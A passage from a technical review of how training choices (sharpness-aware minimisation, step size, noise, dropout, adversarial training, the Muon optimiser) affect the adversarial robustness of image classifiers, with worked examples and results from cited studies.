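The sums are equal because in both networks each input activates one neuron, which outputs 1. The largest curvatures differ because fifty examples share each neuron of the class-average network, so a change to that neuron affects all fifty.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 to improve accuracy on new inputs. It aims to minimise the largest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. Each update has two steps:

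1. Find a harmful parameter change by moving uphill: ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖₂.
2. Update the original parameters with the gradient from the worse point: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε).

This takes two gradients per update, so SAM costs about twice as much as ordinary training.

The kind of flatness SAM favours depends on whether it finds one parameter change ε for the full batch or a separate ε for each example. Near an exact fit, the worst change of size ρ raises the full-batch loss by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature, which favours the thresholded network in the table. With a separate ε for each example, the average rise is about ½ρ² times the sum of the curvatures, and the two networks tie.

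Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained 18-layer residual networks on unperturbed CIFAR images with either SGD or SAM and tested them with 10-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1% for ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255, but only from 8.9% to 15.6% at 2/255. Little of the gain is likely to remain at the usual test size of 8/255.

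Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with AutoAttack in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for ℓ2 perturbations of 32/255, a quarter of the usual size.

| Data | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 / 31.7 | 94.7 / 51.8 | 89.2 / 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.5 / 11.4 | 78.7 / 25.4 | 64.2 / 57.5 |
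| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.4 / 2.5 | 57.7 / 10.4 | 41.6 / 32.8 |

The gain persists under a strong attack at this size, so gradient masking can't explain all of it. It closes between a quarter and two fifths of the gap to adversarial training. The headline result, a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is relative to Adam, which is less robust than SGD. The gains were much smaller on other architectures, at 2.4 points for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer. The exact CIFAR-10 figures are also somewhat uncertain, because one of the paper's tables gives 47.8% and another gives 57.8% for what appears to be the same network with ρ = 0.3.

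Both papers recommend SAM where clean accuracy matters most, but adversarial training with very small perturbations also loses little clean accuracy. In the PGD experiments by Wei, Zhu and Zhang, training on ℓ2 perturbations of 16/255 gave 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% robust accuracy at 32/255. The most robust SAM network, with ρ = 0.4, had 94.7% clean accuracy and 64.4% robust accuracy. With ρ = 0.1, SAM reached 95.6% clean accuracy but only 56.3% robust accuracy. SAM therefore still has only two advantages: it can gain about one point of clean accuracy, and it needs less computation, because their adversarial training used ten PGD steps for every update.

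The theory offered for SAM explains little. Both papers analyse a linear classifier with one strong feature, which a small perturbation can't reverse, and n weak features, each equal to the label times a small number μ plus noise. They measure robustness by the weight on the strong feature relative to the others. Adversarial training with perturbations of size r multiplies this ratio by μ/(μ − r), which is 2 for μ = 0.1 and r = 0.05. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ², or 1.0017 for ρ = 0.05. Even that seems too high, because the proof by Wei, Zhu and Zhang replaces e^(−w²/2n) with e^(−w²). Correcting this gives 1 + ρ²/(3n). SAM still moves the ratio in the right direction, but an effect this small can't account for the measured gains.

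### Flat and still fragile

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily flatness and robustness come apart. They measured sharpness in the last layer by

‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)),

where W is now the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the feature vector that enters it and the p's are the predicted probabilities of the K classes. The last factor vanishes as the network becomes confident. Multiplying W by 10 turns a difference of 5 between two logits into 50, which makes this measure smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁷. It doesn't move the decision boundary at all.

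They tried multipliers from 0.25 to 50 on trained image classifiers. With large multipliers, weak attacks barely raised the loss until the perturbation reached a certain size, and then the loss rose sharply. During a PGD attack of size 8/255, sharpness rose near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss stayed high. The attack had reached a flat region where the network was confidently wrong. Flatness at an input therefore doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

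Walter and colleagues also derived a bound on how much an input perturbation can raise the loss, using sharpness in place of the gradient. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies an error in this bound. At a minimum, the average gradient over the dataset is zero, but the gradients of single examples need not be. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples share the input 1, two with one label and one with the other. The best classifier gives the majority label a probability of ⅔. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the bound allows.

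The omitted gradient also matters in real networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their length. The gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term that the bound had kept. A corrected bound includes both the gradient and the largest distance D between the weight vectors of two classes:

rise in loss ≤ ‖δ‖‖g‖ + D²‖δ‖²/8,

where δ is the change in the features and g the gradient of the loss with respect to them. It applies to inputs only if the layers before the features have a known Lipschitz constant, which brings back the constraint from the previous section.

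### Large steps and small batches

Large steps favour flat minima because they prevent gradient descent from settling at sharp ones. Near a minimum, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by |1 − ηλ|. If η exceeds 2/λ, the distance grows and training moves away. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theory that develops this argument for gradient descent and SGD.

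In the table above, a step size between about 1.2 and 9.9 lets gradient descent settle at a suitably scaled thresholded network but not at the class-average one. Such a step size rules out a fragile solution but does not lead training to a robust one. The effect also fades under the logistic loss, because its curvature shrinks as the output margins grow, until almost any step size is stable.

Neither large steps nor SAM can reach the thresholded network from near-zero parameters, because both preserve the tie between a neuron's weights and its bias. The symmetry argument from the previous section also applies to full-batch training with either method. Other robust networks might be reachable from a random start, but none of the studies discussed here proves or tests whether SAM or large steps avoid feature averaging on clustered data.

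The experimental evidence on adversarial robustness is old or indirect. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. Clean accuracy was about 77% at both batch size 16 and batch size 2,048. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.02 (about 5/255), accuracy was 30.4% at batch size 16 and 3.8% at batch size 2,048. The larger batches led to much sharper minima, as the theory suggests.

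However, the input gradients don't fit that explanation. On test images, the average gradient of the loss was about half as large with batches of 512 as with batches of 16, yet accuracy under attack was only 12.9%, and the attack was weak. Ma and Ying did find smaller output gradients with large steps and small batches on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but the gradient at a data point doesn't show how far the input can move before the prediction changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble* (2021) reports that combinations of networks saved during training are more accurate under PGD when the training steps are larger, up to the point where training fails to converge.

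Large steps have a clearer benefit against spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on datasets such as coloured digits, where colour matches the label in 97.5% of the training images but does not predict it at test time. Larger steps consistently improved test accuracy. On the coloured digits, the choice of step size changed test accuracy by about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network and 31 for a 50-layer residual network.

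They argue that networks learn the easy pattern first and that large steps quickly inflate the logits, so the few training examples that contradict this pattern become confident mistakes. If the logits differ by 1, a misclassified example has about 4 times the loss of a correctly classified one, and if they differ by 5, about 750 times. The misclassified examples therefore dominate the updates and push the network towards the real pattern. This mechanism cannot work on clustered data, because the class average already fits every example.

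The same study found that large steps make networks easier to compress, which may reduce their adversarial robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that loosen when a few neurons or a few directions dominate a layer. In its experiments, networks compressible in this way had lower robust accuracy under a PGD variant that sets its own step size, even after adversarial training. These experiments mostly used penalties and low-rank layers to make networks compressible, so it is only an inference that large steps harm robustness.

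### Gaussian noise on the inputs

Training can also add fresh Gaussian noise to every input, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For small σ, this raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures along the input coordinates. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that, for the square loss near a good fit, this amounts to a penalty on the squared input gradient. Small noise therefore biases training in nearly the same way as the gradient penalties in the previous section, while larger noise also trains the network on points further from the data.

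Random noise is much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. Noise with a typical length of σ√d moves the output of a linear classifier by only about σ‖w‖, whereas an attack of that length moves it by σ√d‖w‖. In the worked example at d = 100, noise with σ = 0.3 has a length of about 3, three times the class-average network's robust radius, but it changes that network's classification less than once in a thousand tries. Training with such noise would therefore do little to favour a more robust network.

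At σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the inputs. The class-average network then gives a wrong answer or an output of zero on about 19% of noisy inputs, while the thresholded network almost never fails. Strong noise therefore favours the robust network here. It also breaks the link between weights and biases, since an example now changes the weights by a multiple of x plus noise. Gradient descent could then reach the thresholded network in principle, but this doesn't prove that it does. Accuracy on noisy images doesn't show how much robustness image classifiers gain from noise, and the studies discussed here include no AutoAttack results for training with noise alone.

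Randomised smoothing uses noise when the classifier makes predictions as well. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this answer has a probability of at least p > ½, no perturbation shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

in ℓ2 can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. On ImageNet, they certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. No attack can undermine such a certificate, apart from a small chance of error in estimating p, but the certificate belongs to the voting procedure and not to the network inside it. Users usually train the network with noise so that its votes agree, and each prediction then takes many passes through the network.

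Voting doesn't make a network more robust if it has learned class averages. In the worked example, this network compares the sums of two equal-sized groups of coordinates. Noise affects both sums in the same way, so voting leaves the decision boundary where it was, and the robust radius stays at 1 for every σ.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off each hidden neuron with probability p at every training step and divides the outputs of the others by 1 − p. For a two-layer network and the loss (1 − q)², averaging over the random choices adds exactly

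(p/(1 − p)) (a₁² + … + aₖ²)

to the loss on each example, where aⱼ is neuron j's contribution to the output. This favours networks that spread the output over many neurons.

In the worked example, this favours the fragile network. With 100 neurons, the robust, thresholded network has one neuron for each input, so the sum of squares is 1. The fragile, class-average network can split each class's output equally among fifty identical neurons, which reduces the sum to 0.02. With p = ½, dropout adds 1 to the loss of the robust network and 0.02 to the loss of the fragile one. A much wider thresholded network could also have copies of each neuron, but at equal width the class-average network still has the smaller penalty.

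*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) found that dropout improved both the accuracy and the robustness of a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. Even with dropout, accuracy on one set of adversarial images was only 19.3%, and the attacks predate the use of PGD as the standard test.

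## Training on worst-case inputs

Random noise rarely changes an input in a direction that fools the network, so adversarial training searches for such a direction at every update and trains the network on the resulting inputs. It usually gave the highest robust accuracy in the earlier comparisons with penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training minimises the average of

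max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over all perturbations with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and r is the permitted size. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this min–max form standard in 2018. For ℓ∞ perturbations, one training step on a mini-batch works as follows.

1. Start each δ at a random point within the permitted size.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and repeat K times: δ ← δ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δ, y)), then clip every entry of δ to between −r and r. This is the PGD attack.
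3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the average loss at the perturbed inputs with respect to θ.
4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η times that gradient.

The third step treats δ as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. This is harmless if δ is the exact and only maximiser, because a slight shift in the maximiser then has no first-order effect on the maximum. In a deep network PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the update is approximate too. With K = 10, the search raises the number of gradient computations per update from one to eleven. A weaker attack needs less computation but risks gradient masking, in which the network lowers the training loss by making the attack fail.

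### The limit for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The loss falls as the output margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ) as small as possible. By the definition of the dual norm, the second term can't go below −r‖w‖*. The smallest margin within reach of the attacker is therefore

y(w·x) − r‖w‖*.

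For a linear classifier, the worst-case perturbation reduces every input's margin by the perturbation size times the dual norm of the weights. Adversarial training of such a classifier is therefore gradient descent on the ordinary loss with this smaller margin.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out where it leads. Let γ be the largest distance, in the attacker's norm, that a linear classifier can keep from every training point. If r is below γ, and with the exponential loss and small enough steps, the weight vector converges to the direction that solves

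minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − r‖w‖* ≥ 1 for every i.

The same direction minimises ‖w‖₂ + c‖w‖* under the ordinary margin constraints, for some constant c that depends on r. Gradient descent is thus still biased towards a small ℓ2 norm, but the attack adds a bias towards a small dual norm.

The effect appears in the earlier 101-dimensional example, where the first coordinate is 10 and the other hundred are 1. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces these to 10 − r and 1 − r, so for r below 1 the weights become proportional to the reduced values. The table gives the distance from either point to the resulting boundary.

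| ℓ∞ perturbation in training | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 or more, but below 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Once the perturbation size r used in training reaches 1, the small coordinates no longer help classify the perturbed inputs, and gradient descent ends at the same classifier as coordinate descent. Training against perturbations of size 1 then protects against perturbations of size nearly 10.

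No linear classifier can withstand perturbations larger than γ, which is 10 in this example. Li, Fang and colleagues proved that, for perturbations this large, the adversarial loss has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus an explicit penalty λ‖w‖* for some λ > 0.

### Faster convergence with ℓ2 perturbations

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so ℓ2 perturbations do not change the limit of gradient descent. Ordinary training already approaches the classifier that is most robust in ℓ2, but adversarial training approaches it much faster.

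Suppose r = 0.95γ. A weight vector of length s in the max-margin direction has a smallest margin of γs on the unperturbed data, but only 0.05γs after the attack, so it has to be about twenty times as long to reach the same loss. The part of the weight vector that points away from the max-margin direction stays bounded, so when the vector is twenty times as long, its angle to that direction is about a twentieth as large.

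Li, Fang and colleagues took this further by moving r closer to γ as the planned number of steps T increases. The error in direction then shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many steps, whereas in ordinary training the number of steps must be squared. The loss on the unperturbed data also falls nearly as fast as e^(−√T), compared with 1/T. But choosing r this way requires knowing γ in advance, and for perturbations in other norms the proved rate is again only logarithmic.

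Their experiments on four points in the plane agreed with the theory. When they trained small networks to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, adversarial training also fitted the unperturbed images faster than ordinary training, though its advantage shrank as the hidden layers became wider. Faster convergence doesn't explain why adversarial training matters so much for image classifiers, since it would only bring a network sooner to a solution that ordinary training approaches anyway. An explanation has to show that adversarial training changes the solution the network approaches.

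### The limit for homogeneous networks

In a homogeneous network the limit does change. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theorem about KKT points to adversarial training. The parameters' direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Tsilivis and colleagues state the theorem under three main conditions. Training follows gradient flow on the worst-case exponential loss, the worst perturbation stays the same when all the parameters grow by a common factor, and the worst-case loss tends to zero.

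Every KKT point satisfies the constraints, so it has a robust radius of at least r on the whole training set. In ordinary training, by contrast, all the KKT points are fragile on nearly orthogonal data. In the worked example with d inputs along the coordinate axes, if d = 100 and the ℓ2 perturbations have size 2, the class-average network violates the constraints however large its outputs are, because its radius is only 1. An attacker can reduce the thresholded network's margins from 1 to no lower than 0.6, so multiplying its outputs by 1.7 is enough to satisfy the constraints.

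Adversarial training also removes an obstacle that no change of loss could. When gradient descent starts near zero and trains on unperturbed inputs, the tie between a neuron's weights and its bias keeps it from reaching the thresholded network. If an attacker switches on a class +1 neuron by slightly raising its coordinate in an input labelled −1, the resulting update lowers the neuron's bias but barely changes its weight on that coordinate. Many such updates could produce the negative biases that the thresholds need.

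The theorem's weak point is its condition that the worst-case loss tends to zero, which assumes that training finds a network that withstands the attack. Training doesn't always find one. By the earlier symmetry argument, a network whose neurons start with equal weights on all the coordinates of a class can never have a radius above 1, so with r = 2 the loss stays well above zero. Random initial weights avoid this exact symmetry, but the theorem doesn't show that training from a random start succeeds on clustered data.

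Lyu and Zhu also cover the perturbations that practical attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and PGD produce. The margin in the limiting problem is the margin on those adversarial examples, so the guarantee is weak if the attack is weak. For deep linear networks on separable data, they prove that the limit is the max-margin classifier of the unperturbed inputs, which matches the linear result for ℓ2 perturbations.

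### The price of implicit bias

Many networks can satisfy the perturbed constraints, and which one the optimiser finds affects performance on new inputs. Adversarially trained networks often classify nearly all of their perturbed training inputs correctly but do far worse on perturbed test inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute part of this gap to an implicit bias that is poorly matched to the attack, and call the lost robust accuracy the "price of implicit bias".

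For linear classifiers, the result about gradient descent extends to steepest descent in any ℓp norm. With infinitely small steps, the worst-case margin, divided by the size of the weight vector in the optimiser's own norm, approaches its largest possible value. Coordinate descent therefore finds the classifier with the smallest ℓ1 norm that withstands the attack, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. At the largest perturbation size that any linear classifier can withstand, all the optimisers reach the same solution.

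The error bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues, introduced earlier, favour a small ℓ1 norm under ℓ∞ attacks only for some data. The table shows which norm the bounds favour when the true weights and the inputs are sparse (few non-zero entries) or dense.

| True weights | Inputs | Very small perturbations | Larger perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | ℓ1 |
| Sparse | Dense | ℓ1 | ℓ1 |
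| Dense | Sparse | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Dense | Dense | Similar | Similar |

In the first row, the attack changes whether ℓ1 or ℓ2 has the smaller bound. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, and the true weights and each input have four non-zero entries, all ±1. Apart from a factor and a term common to both, the bound is 17.8 + 4r for ℓ1 and 4 + 200r for ℓ2. The ℓ2 bound is smaller without an attack, but at r = 0.5 it is about 104, compared with 20 for ℓ1. The ℓ2 bound allows for an attacker who changes all 10,000 coordinates, although only four of them matter.

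Simulations in 512 dimensions, with 64 to 1,024 training points, mostly agreed with the table. When only about four true weights were non-zero and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent even in ordinary training. The gap widened when both methods trained against perturbations a quarter of the largest size the data allowed.

In the dense case, the two optimisers had similar gaps between training and test accuracy after ordinary training. At half the largest perturbation size, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points wider for gradient descent on small training sets, although the bounds had predicted little difference. The bounds are upper limits on the error, so one optimiser can do much better than the other even when their bounds are similar. In the same setting, the better-suited optimiser was less accurate than gradient descent on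 unperturbed test inputs.

Architecture can have the same effect as the optimiser. A diagonal linear network has two parameters for each input coordinate, u and v, and uses u² − v² as the weight. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. The squared parameters behind a weight w must sum to at least |w|, so the smallest sum across all coordinates equals the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Gradient descent on this network therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm, and in the simulations with dense inputs it shared coordinate descent's advantage under ℓ∞ attacks. The proof guarantees only a KKT point, though Tsilivis and colleagues expect a stronger result.

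For ReLU networks, nobody has a comparable formula for which norm suits which attack, so the researchers ran experiments. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, leaving out coordinate descent because it updates one parameter at a time, which is too slow for large networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no biases to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 images. In ordinary training, the two optimisers were about equally accurate on test images. With ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent had 4.1 percentage points higher robust accuracy on test images.

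Convolutional networks on all ten digits gave the opposite ranking, with gradient descent doing better than sign descent. Its lead tended to grow with fewer training images and larger perturbations. This matches the earlier linear examples, where gradient descent also resisted ℓ∞ attacks better, but the results for networks with one hidden layer do not. The experiments show that the optimiser matters more when the task is harder, but they don't establish a rule for choosing one.

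### Adversarial training with Muon

In May 2026, Yan and colleagues tested whether Muon, which gives every weight matrix an update with singular values close to 1, improves adversarial training. Their theory first bounds each matrix's spectral norm. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ and then adds at most about η to its spectral norm. These effects balance when the norm is about 1/λ, so it never exceeds the larger of its starting value and roughly 1/λ.

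At their setting of λ = 0.0005, the ceiling is about 2,000. The largest spectral norms they measured were between 1 and 55, and SGD often had the smallest. The theorem rules out unbounded growth but gives no useful robustness guarantee, since two layers at the ceiling would allow the output to change by four million per unit of change in the input. A second theorem shows that each step lowers the adversarial loss by about η times the sum of the gradient's singular values, minus some error terms, but it does not establish how robust the final network is.

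They trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with a ten-step attack that sets its own step size. The convolutional networks had 11, 48 and 193 million parameters, and the transformers 86 and 303 million. The table gives the clean and robust accuracy, in per cent, of the best network saved during each run after training on ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. AdamW is a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step.

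| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WRN-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks, by about three to five points over SGD, and SGD did best on the other three. AdamW nearly failed on the transformers, where guessing would give 10%. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for Muon's lead, because it persisted under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. (The AutoAttack figures for WRN-34-10 match the main results to two decimal places, so they may be the same measurements and not an additional check.)

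Tuning is a bigger concern. The setup lists a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for the convolutional networks, and SGD's robust accuracy was lower on the largest of them than on the smallest. Some of Muon's lead may therefore come from a learning rate that suits it better.

Muon also learned faster than SGD. A PreActResNet-18 trained with Muon on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations reached 40% to 44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, when one trained with SGD was still at 25% to 35%. A full run took almost the same time with either optimiser, about 52 hours for WRN-34-20.

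Yan and colleagues also compared Muon with SAM on WRN-34-10. The best saved networks were about equally robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, at 46.7% for Muon and 46.1% for SAM. By the end of training, Muon had dropped to 43.8%, while SAM was at 46.2%. SAM's second gradient adds little computation here, since the attack already needs ten gradients. In one comparison, SAM took 12% longer than Muon.

On ImageNet, SGD did best. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations had a robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack of 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW, measured on 2,000 images. Muon needed a far smaller learning rate than SGD in this experiment, and the authors think better tuning might change the ranking. So far, the evidence supports Muon as a good alternative to SGD for some networks and a much safer choice than AdamW, but not as a general improvement.

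### Why adversarial training learns different features

Margin problems describe the end of training. Two other lines of theory track what the neurons learn during training, on data where ordinary training provably fails to produce a robust network.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) models each input as x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are the possible features, the sparse vector z specifies which features are present, and ξ is noise. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), a neuron's weight vector after ordinary training is one feature M_j with a coefficient of constant order, plus all the other features with coefficients of order k/d. The number of features is d, and k is roughly the number present in one input. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weighted sum of the other features a dense mixture.

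Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, and ignore constant factors. Each unwanted coefficient is 0.01. An input of length 1 contains about a hundred features of size 0.1, with mixed signs, so the dense mixture typically changes the neuron's response by only about 0.01. An attacker can add 0.001 of every feature, with signs that match the coefficients. This perturbation has length 0.1 but changes the response by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is as much as a real feature contributes. If many neurons contain similar mixtures, the same perturbation affects them all.

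Ordinary inputs hardly ever trigger the mixture, so ordinary training does little to remove it, but adversarial examples trigger it strongly. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training removes it while changing the weights only slightly, whichever attack algorithm produces the perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account. Perturbations that fooled an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 were dense, and those that fooled an adversarially trained one looked more like parts of real images.

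In this model, an ordinarily trained network is nearly right, and each neuron already responds mainly to one feature. Feature averaging is a more serious fault, because a neuron that averages many clusters has equally large components along all of them. A small correction would not separate the clusters, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training can repair such a network.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study data on which ordinary training learns the wrong features. An input consists of many patches, like the small regions that a convolutional network scans. Each class has one robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and one non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. A cat's ears might be a robust feature and its fur texture a non-robust one. Either feature is enough to classify an unperturbed input.

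The network has one hidden layer, and its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like z³ for small positive z. Early in training, how fast it learns a feature therefore depends on the sum of the cubes of that feature's strengths across patches. If one patch contains the robust feature at strength 10 and 10,000 patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1, the sums are 1,000 and 10,000. The network learns the non-robust feature first, and once that feature fits the labels, little gradient remains for the robust one.

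An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1 can erase the non-robust feature from every patch but can only reduce the robust one from 10 to 9. The sums are then 729 for the robust feature and 0 for the non-robust one. Li and Li proved that adversarial training, with a single large gradient step as the attack, makes the network learn robust features more strongly and suppresses its learning of non-robust ones. Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN supported this.

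The assumptions are favourable. Each feature lies along its own coordinate axis, each patch contains only one feature, the perturbation is about as large as the weak feature, and the dimension is a large power of the number of classes. The result still explains why ordinary training is fragile, which the linear theory can't. Li and Li point out that, for linear models of Gaussian clusters with ℓ2 perturbations, ordinary and adversarial training have the same limit. In their model, robust and fragile solutions both fit the data, and the training inputs determine which one gradient descent finds.

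### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

Networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, such as those of Yan and colleagues, score well below the best published results. More data makes the largest difference. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million images from a generative model to reach 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to about 74% in 2024. On ImageNet, Chang Liu and colleagues reported 59.6% at 4/255 in 2023 with a large transformer.

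Tsilivis and colleagues describe progress as stagnant and mostly dependent on extreme amounts of synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the effects of network size, data and computation, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. People did no better than that in the group's small test, because some perturbed images no longer clearly showed the original object. The gap between measured robust accuracy and 100% therefore overstates how much a better training method could gain.

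### Overfitting

Robust accuracy on test images often rises early in training and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving, which is called robust overfitting. When Yan and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with SGD, robust accuracy fell from 44.1% at its best to 37.2% at the end, even though clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5%. With Muon, ViT-B's robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to 19.9%. The usual remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

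Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias may contribute, since its effect appears late in training. In their experiment with 2s and 7s, gradient descent overfitted in this way and sign descent did not. This result is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't establish it, because the two optimisers differ in more than what they converge to.

### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations it uses. The table shows the percentage accuracy of WRN-34-10 after Yan and colleagues trained it with Muon on different perturbations. The perturbation sizes are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

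| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.2 | 46.7 | 58.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| ℓ2 | 90.0 | 26.9 | 68.2 | 26.0 | 21.6 |
| ℓ1 | 78.8 | 24.9 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 24.9 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 73.3 | 38.9 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 37.9 |

A network that looked robust in the standard ℓ∞ test kept less than 5% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack. Choosing one of two norms at random for each mini-batch gave much better protection overall, but lowered accuracy by eight points under the ℓ∞ attack and by ten points on clean inputs. The transformers were less specialised, and after ℓ∞ training ViT-B kept 28.0% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack with Muon and 32.6% with SGD.

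Late training can also undo this broader protection. When WRN-34-20 was trained with Muon on both norms, accuracy under the ℓ1 attack fell from 47.7% in the best saved network to 11.1% in the final one. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, so monitoring that attack alone would have missed most of the decline.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Ordinary training gives about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the ℓ∞-trained convolutional networks of Yan and colleagues reached between 65% and 83%. In the earlier ImageNet comparison, adversarial training lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 77.2%.

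Some data make such a loss unavoidable. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a case in which one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features together predict it almost perfectly. A small perturbation can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust. To get the remaining examples right, a classifier has to rely on the weak features, and they proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

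Real images probably contain some features of this kind, but they don't explain all of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that reached 74% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of any ℓ∞-trained network in the Muon study. Much of the usual loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from too little data and too small a network.

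## Changing the labels or the activation function

Either training with finer labels or replacing ReLU with a polynomial activation function provably leads gradient descent to a robust network on the clustered data where plain training averages features. Neither change requires perturbed inputs, and both stop a neuron from representing several clusters.

### Training on cluster labels

Li and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent averages features on this data, also studied training with each example labelled by its cluster, numbered from 1 to k, instead of its class. Their network has no biases and k outputs, each the average of its own small group of ReLU neurons. Softmax turns the outputs into probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, and training minimises the cross-entropy on the cluster labels. To predict the class, the network adds the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those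 of the negative ones.

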